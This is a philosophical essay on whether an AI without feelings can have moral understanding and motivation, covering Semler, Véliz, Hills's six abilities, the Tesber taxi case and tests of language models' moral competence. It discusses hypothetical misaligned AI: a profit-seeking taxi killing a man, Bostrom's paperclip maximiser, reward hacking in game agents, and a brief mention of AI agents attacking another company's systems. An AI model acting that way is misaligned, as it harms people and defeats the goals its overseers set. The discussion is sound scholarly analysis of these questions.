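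Many concepts have nothing to do with feeling, including subtraction, atoms, and some that matter in morality, such as democracy and equality. We can also have concepts of things we could feel but never have felt. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know what it is and that it is rough, and someone who has never had a promise to them broken can know what a promise is.

Pain is a harder case, because what it feels like seems to be the most important thing about it. Semler replies that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. A robot with this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. She adds that nobody grasps any concept completely, and that the robot would know enough to work out what its obligations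 were and how to fulfil them.

Semler thinks Rodogno sets the standard for having a concept too high. The blind woman may miss some inferences, but it is implausible that she has no concept of red. Semler compares her to Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows everything about the physical world but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns something when she first sees red, but Semler thinks they all assume she already had the concept. The blind woman could also learn many of the connections Rodogno has in mind. She could find out that blue makes people calm, study what happens in their brains, and guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red.

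Rodogno also holds that people need emotions to learn the concept of wrongness as they grow up. Semler accepts that emotions are important in how people learn morality, but thinks another kind of agent might learn the concept from examples or definitions.

Finally, Semler points out that a zombie would apply the word "wrong" exactly as we do. But philosophers have stipulated that it would, so the example is no evidence that engineers could build a machine that used the word correctly without feeling anything. Semler allows that whether they could may be an open empirical question. A follower of Rodogno could also grant that the zombie uses the word correctly but say that it does not grasp what it is talking about. They would then be disputing the zombie's understanding, and no longer whether it has the concept.

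### Six abilities

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor hold that moral agents understand the fabric of moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense". Semler doubts that most people meet this standard, since even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views fit together. She prefers an account by Hills, who identifies six abilities a person needs to understand why something is so.

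To apply Hills's conditions to Ruth's robot, let *p* be the claim that it would be wrong to give Ruth a second tablet tonight, and let *q* be the reason, which is that the tablet would endanger her breathing. Hills also requires the agent to handle a similar claim, *p′*, with a similar reason, *q′*. Suppose Ruth's neighbour George has been drinking whisky and asks for a strong painkiller. Then *p′* is that it would be wrong to give him the painkiller, and *q′* is that mixing it with whisky could stop his breathing.

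| Ability | What the robot would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Follow the nurse when she explains why the second tablet would be wrong |
| Explain why *p* in its own words | Explain it to Ruth's daughter without repeating what the nurse said |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Learn that the tablet would endanger Ruth's breathing, and conclude that it would be wrong to give it to her |
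| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Learn what the mixture could do to George, and conclude that it would be wrong to give him the painkiller |
| Give *q* as the explanation of *p* | Learn that the tablet would be wrong, and identify the danger as the reason and not the late hour |
| Give *q′* as the explanation of *p′* | Learn that the painkiller would be wrong, and identify the mixture as the reason |

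A robot that only followed a rule about sleeping tablets would have no basis for a decision in George's case. Gudmunsen's moral decision machine might find an earlier case like George's and copy the right decision, but might be unable to state the reason for it.

Semler argues that none of the six abilities requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply moral concepts in new situations. That seems right. But a machine could produce a good explanation without having these abilities, since it might be repeating something from its training data. Semler concludes in her thesis that existing AI systems lack moral understanding.

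One might object that the list puts too much weight on explaining. Paulina Sliwa argues that people sometimes know, for example, that a remark was cruel without being able to explain why. On her view, moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, and emotional experience gives us a more complete idea of what makes an action wrong. But she also thinks emotion is only one of several ways people can reach moral understanding. Semler can therefore accept much of Sliwa's view. She concedes that an agent without feelings might have a less rich conception of wrongness than ours, but thinks it could still understand enough to be a moral agent.

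Véliz could say that the list is incomplete. Suppose Ruth has broken her wrist, and her daughter asks the robot why it would be wrong to make Ruth wait until morning for a painkiller. The robot says that Ruth would be in pain all night. If the daughter asks what is so bad about that, it can say that people hate pain and will give up a great deal to avoid it. A nurse might say the same, but she would also know from her own experience why people hate it. The robot has to take this on trust, much as Eleanor took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong.

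Semler could answer that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that the nurse has nothing to add to what the robot said. She knows the same facts about pain, but in a different way. The two philosophers disagree about whether knowing them in that way is part of moral understanding. Hills's six abilities cannot settle this disagreement, because an agent could have all six whether or not it knows the facts in that way.

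### Psychopathy and autism

Some philosophers have looked for evidence in people whose emotions or empathy are unusual. Véliz discusses psychopaths, who are as intelligent as other adults and can report what people consider right and wrong, but show no genuine remorse and apparently feel no sympathy for their victims. Following Neil Levy, she argues that they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons, and so are not full moral agents. She uses this argument against the suggestion that algorithms would become moral agents if they were intelligent enough.

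Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they might seem to be a counterexample to a theory that bases moral agency on sentience. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Moral emotions such as compassion and guilt may be necessary too, and only a sentient being can have them. She also cites research in which the psychopaths who tolerated pain best tended to be the most callous, and suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because something else might make a person both callous and tolerant of pain, and someone who can tolerate more pain does not necessarily feel it less.

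As Semler reports it, Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack empathy and yet deliberate about morality and make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola responded by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. According to research that Semler cites, psychopaths have a lot of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while the reverse is true of autistic people. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. If she is right, a machine without feelings could not be a moral agent, however well it could tell what other people felt.

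Semler offers two other explanations of psychopaths' behaviour. They may be bad moral agents who understand morality but choose to ignore it or are not motivated to act on it. Or they may not be moral agents, but for a reason unrelated to affective empathy. Psychopaths have many problems governing their behaviour rationally, which could make them less responsive to reasons.

To find out what affective empathy contributes, researchers would need to study people who lacked it but were otherwise typical. Psychopaths do not fit that description, and both psychopaths and autistic people vary within their groups. The research could at best show whether moral understanding depends on sharing other people's feelings, not whether it depends on having feelings at all, because everyone in these studies is conscious. Even a psychopath who has never felt sorry for anyone knows what pain is like. Semler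 acknowledges that no being exists that has only cognitive empathy, so there is no empirical evidence about whether one could be a moral agent.

If anything, the evidence about psychopaths supports Rodogno more than Véliz. Psychopaths know what pain feels like, so if she is right that they do not understand morality, they must lack something else, and moral emotion is the obvious candidate. A machine that could feel pain but not compassion or guilt would then understand morality no better than they do. Véliz can still maintain that sentience is the basis of such emotions, but she needs a separate argument that understanding morality requires them.

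### How far one's own experience reaches

Véliz thinks that having a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough to understand why pain matters, because we can use our own suffering to imagine other people's. We don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to help her.

Semler argues that we learn less from our own experience than this suggests. In one of her examples, Mel has been sad but never depressed. If Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis, a depressed person would have grounds for criticising her. People can also understand the moral importance of experiences they have not had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one is morally significant. A man can understand that the way a workplace treats women matters, and saying that he can't would excuse him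 too easily if he ignored it.

Semler agrees with Lidal Dror that oppressed people often have an advantage in understanding oppression, because they tend to have more relevant experience and more motivation to learn about it. But both think that other people could in principle learn the same things. Dror thinks it matters that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. Similarly, Cillian may understand disloyalty more deeply after a friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal himself. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what it is like to be one.

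These examples are less damaging to Véliz than they may seem. Mel's sadness may not be enough for her to understand depression, but Véliz could still say that Mel would understand it even less if she had never felt anything. We can't imagine exactly how an octopus's pain feels, but we take it to be pain, and our idea of pain may come partly from our own. Semler herself points out that the people in her examples lack only particular experiences, so the examples don't show that a being with no experience at all could understand morality. She admits that her claim is somewhat speculative, since no such being exists.

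She responds that anyone who, like Véliz, thinks moral understanding requires a minimum of feeling must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt some pain helps an agent understand the rest of morality. The second is hard to explain, because stubbing a toe does not seem to help anyone see what is wrong with rigging an election or secretly reading a friend's diary.

Véliz could reply that such acts are wrong because people care about their votes and their privacy, and that only a being with feelings knows what it is to care. Her case then depends on the claim that valuing requires feeling. She supports this mainly by describing how people make decisions, flinching when they imagine hurting someone and smiling when they imagine making someone happy. Semler accepts the description but denies that every moral agent must work the same way. People sometimes make moral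 decisions without any such feeling, and we don't conclude that they were unresponsive to moral reasons. For example, an experienced nurse may refuse a dangerous request without feeling anything in particular. Véliz can point out that the nurse still knows what pain is like, but she has not shown that this knowledge makes the refusal a response to a moral reason.

It is not obvious that the burden of proof should fall only on Véliz. Every uncontroversial example of a moral agent is conscious, which may favor her view that moral agency requires consciousness. But a feature that all these agents share need not be a requirement, since they all have livers too. Semler says that an agent with only the third-person concept of pain would know enough to be a moral agent, but she gives no independent standard for how much is enough.

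The missing knowledge may also matter more than Semler allows. The woman and her zombie twin react to a hot stove in exactly the same way, but if burns matter morally because of how they feel, the woman's burn matters much more. A robot that understood pain only through its causes and effects could not tell why. Semler can reply that someone could tell her robot that there is something it is like to be the woman, and that this is important. But the robot would then have to take other people's word for the fact that makes the difference. Véliz does not give this argument, though it would help to explain why knowing that pain is bad might not be enough. The argument is not decisive, because people also rely on others for much of what they know about suffering, and we do not usually say that they fail to understand why it matters.

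### An agent that nobody can wrong

Suppose Semler is right, and Ruth's robot is a moral agent but not a moral patient, because it feels nothing. If it lied to Ruth about her medicine, it would wrong her, and her family could rightly hold it responsible. But they could not wrong the robot, even by blaming it for a lie they knew it had never told.

Véliz assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient. If that is true, and only conscious beings can be moral patients, then moral agents must be conscious. But Véliz states the assumption in a footnote and does not defend it. The people we know are both agents and patients, but that does not show that a machine agent would also be a patient. Semler thinks that her argument might instead give us reason to question the assumption.

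The robot might also be a moral patient if Mogensen is right that autonomy can be enough for moral standing. In his terms, the morality of respect would protect an autonomous robot, although the morality of humanity would not. People might wrong the robot by overriding its decisions, even though they could not make it suffer. Semler's four capacities may not be enough for this kind of autonomy, so her view does not settle whether the robot would have this standing.

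Semler argues in her thesis that an agent's lack of consciousness would bar it from some roles in the moral community. It would feel no pain or anger at injustice and no pleasure in doing the right thing. Her example is a robot judge. If a robot could be a moral agent without being conscious, people who objected to its sentencing criminals would have to explain why a judge needs to be conscious, rather than just deny that the robot was a moral agent. They might argue that nobody should send a person to prison without some idea of what it is like to suffer there.

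## Moral motivation, from simple desires to caring and reflection

Semler's robot judge might understand why a sentence would be unjust and still have no wish to avoid passing it. A nurse may likewise know why a patient needs help and not care. Many philosophers think that what an agent cares about determines whether its conduct deserves moral praise or criticism, so they need to say what caring requires. On the most minimal account, an agent cares about something if it desires that thing for its own sake, and a fairly simple machine can have such a desire.

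### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger and colleagues defend this answer with a pair of cases. Travis drives a taxi, and his main aim at work is to make as much money as possible. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is looking. One night he sees a man lying in a long, narrow lane. There is no room to drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. Travis's passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there, so he runs the man over.

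Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same aim, and it has learned the same things about traffic rules. In the same lane, it detects the man, detects that nobody is watching, and infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit. It runs him over too.

Altehenger and colleagues assume that Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. An action's quality of will is the good will, ill will or indifference it expresses towards such considerations, and Travis's action shows a lack of good will. Tesber seems just as indifferent. Altehenger and colleagues argue that its indifference is literal, against the possible objection that a machine is "indifferent" only in a metaphorical sense and so only Travis is blameworthy.

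They take their account of caring from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which equates caring about something with intrinsically desiring it. On this account, an agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The desire or its absence must also make sense of the act, given what the agent wants.

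An agent can desire what is right without thinking of it as right. If utilitarianism is true, for example, an agent that desires to maximise happiness desires what is right. An agent can also desire just part of what is right, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing people. Tesber has none of these desires, because its only intrinsic desire on the road is for profit. A healthcare robot that acted from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will. A combat drone whose only desire in battle was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will.

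### Four theories of desire

Véliz holds that only beings with feelings can value anything, and denies that algorithms have desires or a quality of will. Altehenger and colleagues reply by going through the main theories of desire.

On a simple dispositional theory, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if it does not depend on a more basic one. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to maximise profit, and this tendency does not depend on a deeper aim. Altehenger and colleagues consider the objection that Tesber's representations are not beliefs, perhaps because real beliefs help to produce speech. They answer that this standard would also deny desires to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to use language.

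On teleofunctional theories, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such actions. In animals, that function comes from evolution or learning. Altehenger and colleagues think it can also come from a designer's intentions, since otherwise even an android that processed information exactly as we do would have no desires. But these theories also define desires partly in terms of beliefs. If Gudmunsen is right that, on the related theory of teleosemantics, machines probably lack beliefs, then it is also doubtful that Tesber desires profit.

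The phenomenological theory, which Altehenger and colleagues associate with Galen Strawson, gives much weaker support than the other theories to the claim that Tesber has desires. It identifies a desire with a disposition to have certain feelings, such as pleasure at coming to believe that one has got what one wanted. Altehenger and colleagues argue that nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule out that Tesber has such feelings, and therefore desires.

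Semler gives a reason to doubt theories that base desire on pleasure. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and wanting it need not feel like anything to her. Semler also repeats the objection that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is not the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. Strawson's version may escape this objection because it identifies the desire with the disposition to feel pleasure, not with the pleasure itself.

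### The reward theory in numbers

Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory, which says that intrinsic desires are states of a system that learns from rewards. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate it with a man dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes his brain more likely to release a positive learning signal, which strengthens the connection between what he saw and what he did, so he is more likely to make the same step next time. According to the theory, he intrinsically desires that people smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way.

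The smile must be at least partly unexpected, and a standard rule from reinforcement learning shows why. Suppose that Tesber keeps an estimate of the profit from each route and updates it after every trip:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (actual profit − old estimate).

The part in brackets is the learning signal, and 0.5 is the learning rate, which sets how far one trip can change the estimate. Tesber expects £11 from the main road and £10 from a back street, so it normally takes the main road. Then roadworks force it into the back street, where it earns £14.

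| Trip by the back street | Expected profit | Actual profit | Learning signal | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £10 | £14 | +4 | £12 |
| Second | £12 | £14 | +2 | £13 |
| Third | £13 | £14 | +1 | £13.50 |

After one trip, the back street has the higher estimate, so Tesber will keep using it when the roadworks end. The signal shrinks as Tesber comes to expect the money.

According to the reward theory, Tesber desires profit because profit produces the signal. If the bends in the back street make a passenger sick, the calculation does not change, so Tesber does not care about her sickness. Engineers could change this by subtracting £5 whenever a passenger was sick. The first trip would then count as £9, the signal would be −1, and the estimate would fall to £9.50. Tesber would return to the main road and, by the theory's standard, would have acquired an aversion to making passengers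 sick.

### Does a system that has stopped learning still want anything?

Companies often train a system and then deploy it without letting it learn further. Suppose engineers switch off Tesber's reward mechanism on Tuesday morning, so that no profit or loss will change how it drives. That night it encounters the man in the lane, makes the same calculation it would have made on Monday, and runs him over.

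If having an intrinsic desire is having a reward system that responds in a certain way, Tesber seems to have desired profit on Monday but not on Tuesday. It would then not be blameworthy on Tuesday, because none of its desires would make sense of running the man over. This is hard to believe, since nothing that led to the man's death has changed.

Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this result because they hold that intrinsic desires commonly cause impulses to act but need not do so. This suggests that the impulse might continue without the desire. Habits can outlast desires, as when a retired bus driver turns into her old depot on the way to the shops. But habit may not explain Tesber's behaviour, because a habit is usually a fixed response to a familiar situation, and Tesber can still work out which option will earn most in a lane it has never seen before.

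They could also say that the desire survives as an unused disposition, as salt remains soluble in a sealed jar. This is plausible if the engineers have only paused a mechanism inside the car, but less so if the mechanism was never there. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that in standard reinforcement learning the system learns to optimise a reward function that comes from outside it. If the company's computers added up the profits and adjusted Tesber's settings, Tesber might never have represented its profits, even while it was learning. On the reward theory, it would then never have desired them.

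The dispositional theory avoids these problems, because on Tuesday Tesber still tends to do whatever it expects to be profitable. Altehenger and colleagues can therefore keep their conclusion about systems that no longer learn, but they must give up the theory of desire that Arpaly and Schroeder prefer.

### Explaining an act by a missing desire

Even if Tesber has desires, Altehenger and colleagues must show that it runs the man over because it lacks a moral desire. It is not enough to show that Tesber would have stopped if it had wanted to avoid killing people. For example, last year's crops would not have failed if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth. The aliens' absence is still not why the crops failed, though a lack of rain may well be.

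Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference in terms of nearby possible worlds, which are ways things could easily have gone. The rains could easily have come and saved the crops, but there was no real prospect of aliens helping. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire to avoid killing people. Its designers could have given it one, or it could have learned one in a different environment. With that desire it would have stopped, so the lack of it helps explain the man's death.

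One could object that this shows only that engineers can reprogram Tesber. A robot lawnmower may kill a hedgehog because it has no sensor for small animals, and the manufacturer could easily have fitted one, but nobody would accuse the mower of lacking good will. Altehenger and colleagues can reply that the mower has no desires, whereas Tesber chooses what to do based on what it wants. Their case for saying that Tesber has a will would then rest on the theories of desire, and the nearby worlds would show only that the missing desire explains what Tesber did.

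They also use nearby worlds to answer the objection that their account blames toddlers and dogs, who lack many moral desires too. They say biology prevents toddlers and dogs from acquiring sophisticated desires, such as the desire to avoid killing people. No nearby world contains a dog with that desire, so its absence does not explain why a dog attacks someone.

This answer makes blame depend on how easily someone else could have changed the agent. If a vet invented an implant that gave dogs the desire to avoid killing people, dogs without the implant would become open to blame although nothing about them had changed. If Tesber's makers had built the pursuit of profit so deeply into its circuits that no other design was feasible, Tesber would escape blame for the same act. Yet Altehenger and colleagues say of manipulated agents that ruthless conduct is ruthless wherever the ruthlessness came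 from. If the origin of the ruthlessness does not matter, it is hard to see why it should matter how easily engineers could have prevented it.

Some animals may also have simpler moral desires. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, describes a dog in Chile that weaved through traffic on a busy highway to drag an unconscious dog to safety. A dog may be able to want to help a companion in distress even if it cannot want to avoid killing people. If so, another dog that trotted past could easily have wanted to help, and the lack of that desire could explain why it did not stop.

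Altehenger and colleagues' second reply is that it would not matter much if toddlers and dogs did turn out to be blameworthy, because they would be so only in the attributability sense, which licenses disapproval but not punishment. This reply is more consistent with the rest of their account than the first, though many people will still hesitate to pass moral judgement on a two-year-old.

### Moved by moral considerations but not responsible

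In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012) offers a way to attribute moral motives to animals without blaming them. He describes an elephant, Grace, who finds Eleanor, the matriarch of another family, dying and unable to stand. Grace helps her to her feet and gently pushes her to make her walk. When Eleanor falls again, Grace cries out, tries once more to lift her, and stays beside her for an hour as it gets dark. We would call a human who did this compassionate. Rowlands argues that there is no conceptual obstacle to saying the same of Grace, though only observation could show whether it is true.

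He calls an animal like Grace a moral subject, which he defines as a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. A moral agent is also responsible for its motives and actions. He supports the distinction with a story in which his wife hypnotises him so that he longs to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire motivates him to mop, but he deserves no praise for the clean floor because the desire is outside his control. He concludes that the question of what motivates someone is separate from whether we can hold them responsible for it.

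On Rowlands's account, Grace can have a moral motive without thinking in moral terms, because whether an emotion is in order can depend on a moral truth that the one feeling it can't state. Suppose Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. His indignation is mistaken if she didn't, and misplaced if she did but had every right to. It is in order only if Jones acted wrongly, whether or not Smith could say so. Similarly, Grace's compassion is in order only if Eleanor's distress is bad. Rowlands counts it as a moral emotion because of this connection to a moral truth.

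Delon doubts that moral subjects can be distinguished from responsible agents. On a quality-of-will theory, an act that expresses concern for others already seems to deserve some credit, so Grace would be responsible. Rowlands could insist that responsibility requires more, such as the ability to examine one's own motives. But he would then need to explain why this ability matters for responsibility when he denies that it matters for moral motivation. Delon considers whether responsibility might come in degrees or different kinds, which would allow Grace to have some.

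A robot that has Ruth's safety as its final aim might also be a moral subject, even if nobody could fittingly hold it to account. Misselhorn gives her functional agents much the same status. Rowlands's own account of moral subjects would probably exclude a robot without feelings, because he bases moral motives on emotions. On Delon's reading, Grace has a reason to help partly because she experiences Eleanor's distress as unpleasant.

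### Caring, judging and reflecting

Other philosophers think that caring takes more than desire. David Shoemaker identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions. A nurse who cares about Ruth might be anxious when Ruth's breathing slows and relieved when it recovers. For Chandra Sripada, caring is a complex motivational state closely connected to what the agent judges worthwhile or right. The same nurse would tend to judge that Ruth's safety is worth some trouble. Altehenger and colleagues set these two accounts aside because they do not want to claim that machines have emotions or make such judgements. They add that a machine that had such emotions or made such judgements could be blameworthy on these accounts too.

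Addiction suggests a reason to want a richer account. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *In Praise of Desire* explains that, on the book's theory, an addictive drug produces an artificial learning signal, which can make the desire for the drug grow without limit. Addicts may then want the drug far more than they want to do what is right. This would make them typical bad agents, but we do not usually see them that way. Sripada could say that addicts who think the drug worthless do not really care about it, however much they crave it. Tesber makes no judgement about whether profit is worthwhile, so on Sripada's account its desire for profit may not amount to caring either.

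The conference abstract *Desire homuncularism* develops a suggestion from Dennett's late work, that an agent can really care about something only if it consists of parts that care in simpler ways. It compares a company with a volunteer club. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's goals change when members join or leave, because those goals come from what the members want. A false figure in a spreadsheet might satisfy the company's goal, but satisfying the club's goals falsely would require fooling each member. The abstract suggests that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is more like the company, and that language models may be too.

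This would explain why many people feel that AlphaGo does not really care about winning. But being hard to fool is not the same as caring. A mother who hears a false report that her son is safe may stop worrying at once, even though she cared about him all along. The view also allows that machines could care, since it requires a particular organisation rather than living tissue.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard sets a different condition. In a passage that Rowlands quotes, she says that an animal acting on instinct is aware of an object as frightening or desirable and acts accordingly. A rational being is also aware that it fears or desires the object and that this inclines it to act, so it can ask whether it should. Korsgaard thinks this ability to judge what one ought to do, and to act on that judgement, is the essence of morality. On her view, compassion that moves Grace towards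 Eleanor without this judgement is not a moral motive.

A language model can easily write, "I am inclined to refuse this request, but should I?" If its answer has no effect on whether it refuses, it has only described reflection, because Korsgaard's condition requires the judgement to govern the action.

Rowlands traces the Kantian view to the principle that "ought" implies "can". On this view, it makes no sense to say that someone ought to resist a motive he cannot control, and control seems to require awareness. Rowlands imagines a man who has no access to any of his motives and is puzzled to find himself stepping back whenever a bus speeds towards him. The man may not be an agent, but something still motivates him. Rowlands asks why a motive must be under its owner's control to be moral. He also argues that the appeal to control leads to a regress, because if a motive needs scrutiny before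 it can count as moral, we can ask whether the motive behind that scrutiny needs it too.

In *Animal Morality*, Schrynemakers (2022) accepts that moral motives require control but denies that control requires reflection. She argues that animals can choose between motives unconsciously, without being aware of their reasons as reasons. A robot that weighed Ruth's safety against her wishes might have this kind of control without the reflection Korsgaard has in mind.

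Semler argues that moral motivation doesn't require feeling, and that an agent without consciousness could still desire that other people are well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying desires about itself would give it no pleasure. She points out that most philosophers reject the view that we do everything for our own pleasure. People sometimes help because it is right, or for someone else's sake, regardless of how it will make them feel.

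This shows that a moral act need not aim at feeling good, but feelings might still be what motivates us. A man may visit a sick friend without doing it to feel better, yet he might never have gone if he hadn't felt sorry for her. Semler allows that an agent without feelings would need something else to motivate it. On the dispositional theory, a desire alone can motivate it.

### Judging without being moved

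Semler's agent has moral beliefs and a separate desire to act on them. Motivational internalists think the two cannot be wholly separate, because anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, imagines that you persuade a friend on election day that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, announces that he is going home to bed, and says he doesn't see why knowing he ought to vote should give him any motive to do so. You would be baffled, and might doubt that he had really agreed.

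Externalists reply that there could be amoralists, people who sincerely make moral judgements but are unmoved by them. Bromwich mentions a bully who taunts an overweight classmate while readily admitting that he shouldn't, and a mother with postpartum depression who cannot bring herself to feed her baby regularly although she firmly believes it is wrong to neglect him. Richard Joyce describes Eugenie, a well-brought-up girl corrupted by libertines. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked.

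R. M. Hare replied that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, so that when they call something wrong, they mean only that other people judge it wrong. Michael Smith restricted internalism to the claim that a moral judgement motivates if other things are equal. The depressed mother can then count as judging sincerely, but Smith thought amoralists try to make moral judgements and fail.

Bromwich defends the unrestricted version. She thinks the examples rely on the assumption that anyone who applies "wrong" to the right things understands what it means. To challenge this, she adapts an example from Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can reliably pick out sofas, but he believes that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He uses the word "sofa" correctly without understanding what a sofa is. The example undermines the assumption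 but does not show that amoralists lack understanding. Albert goes wrong because he has a false theory about sofas, and Bromwich accepts that an amoralist need not have a false theory about morality.

Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, argues that nobody has found a clear example of an amoralist. Such a person would have to use moral concepts competently, make a sincere moral judgement, and have no motivation at all to act on it. The lack of motivation is especially hard to establish, because someone who fails to act may have had a motive that a stronger one outweighed. Psychopaths are the usual candidates, but Milevski cites studies in which they had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. In another study, they rated a man running from a monster and a man surfing a large wave as similarly positive. Other researchers think that psychopaths know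 what is wrong but do not care, and Milevski acknowledges that the question remains open.

If internalism is true, a machine that says what it morally ought to do either has some motivation to do it or is not making a moral judgement. Suppose Ruth's robot says it would be wrong to open the drawer and then opens it. An internalist could say the robot had some motivation to keep the drawer shut, but something else outweighed it. This is easier to check in a robot than in a person, because engineers could gradually weaken every consideration in favour of opening the drawer and see whether the verdict ever made a difference. If the component that produces the verdict has no influence on the robot's decisions, the internalist must conclude that the robot only uttered the words. An externalist could say it made a moral judgement and did not care. Both would still predict the same behaviour when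 the robot is alone with Ruth.

Internalism also applies only to judgements about what one ought to do oneself. A chatbot that tells Ruth's daughter what she ought to do has not judged that it ought to do anything, so internalism implies nothing about whether the chatbot has a motive to act.

### Must a superintelligence be moral?

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. This implies that a superintelligence, a machine vastly more intelligent than people, could have bad goals. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

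Dung discusses an argument from Olle Häggström that internalism would rule this out. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, the superintelligence would be motivated to act on them. These premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards externalism.

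Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what intelligent beings will want. Internalism allows that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. For Altehenger and colleagues, the machine could lack good will whether or not it made moral judgements.

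Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine better than us at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so able to see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Dung accepts that such a machine might write excellent papers on ethics. But if paperclips are all it wants, it has no motive to replace that goal, since that would normally mean fewer paperclips. People do sometimes revise their deepest aims, but Dung suggests that they may not revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that in many AI systems training fixes the final goals independently of how well the system reasons.

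To support this, Dung points out that engineers can use reinforcement learning to make a system good at optimising almost any reward function. Some programs have learned to go round in circles in a video game because this earned rewards, although nobody meant them to play that way. Dung concludes that intelligence and final goals are independent in such systems, at least if the reward function determines the final goal.

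That condition is doubtful. The CoinRun program, for example, acquired a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. We therefore cannot infer a system's goals from its reward function alone, though this does not make bad goals any less likely. Dung's argument also does not exclude Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of the world may be closely connected with learning to respond to its other features. If so, training that made a system generally capable might tend to give it some moral concerns as well. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks with just any reward function.

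## What tests of current language models show about their reasons and motives

If training can give a system moral concerns that nobody intended, as Railton's suggestion implies, researchers need a way to find out which concerns it has. Asking a language model is not enough, because it has learned from so much human writing about guilt, kindness and duty that it can describe almost any motive on request. Researchers have therefore tested whether models' moral verdicts depend on the right facts, whether their choices fit a single ranking, and whether their written reasons are the ones that affected their answers. In one case, investigators also tried to find out why hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company's systems.

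### Right answers and relevant facts

Models often give moral advice that people like. *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025, mentions several blind comparisons in which raters thought models' moral reasoning was at least as good as people's. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current systems probably reason better about morality than the median human.

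The philosopher Joshua May thinks such results show less than they seem to. In an interview with his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), he distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper performs well in this sense. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), which May wrote with Haas and others at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that existing tests cannot establish competence.

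Models have probably already read the standard dilemmas, along with what philosophers have said about them, so May and his co-authors want questions that no model has seen. They offer one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Small changes in format can also change the answer. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply.

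They propose varying many features of each scenario, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. In Ruth's case, the verdict on a second sleeping tablet should depend on when she took her last dose but not on her surname. A model that refused every request for a tablet would pass the surname check but fail the dose check. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he allows that future ones might be.

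Few of the tests that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed come close to this design. All but one of the 69 papers score the model's verdict, and 52 compare it with a reference answer, often the judgement of paid crowd workers. Only 28 check whether a model judges similar cases consistently. Newer work focuses more on reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assesses the procedure a model uses to reach a moral conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

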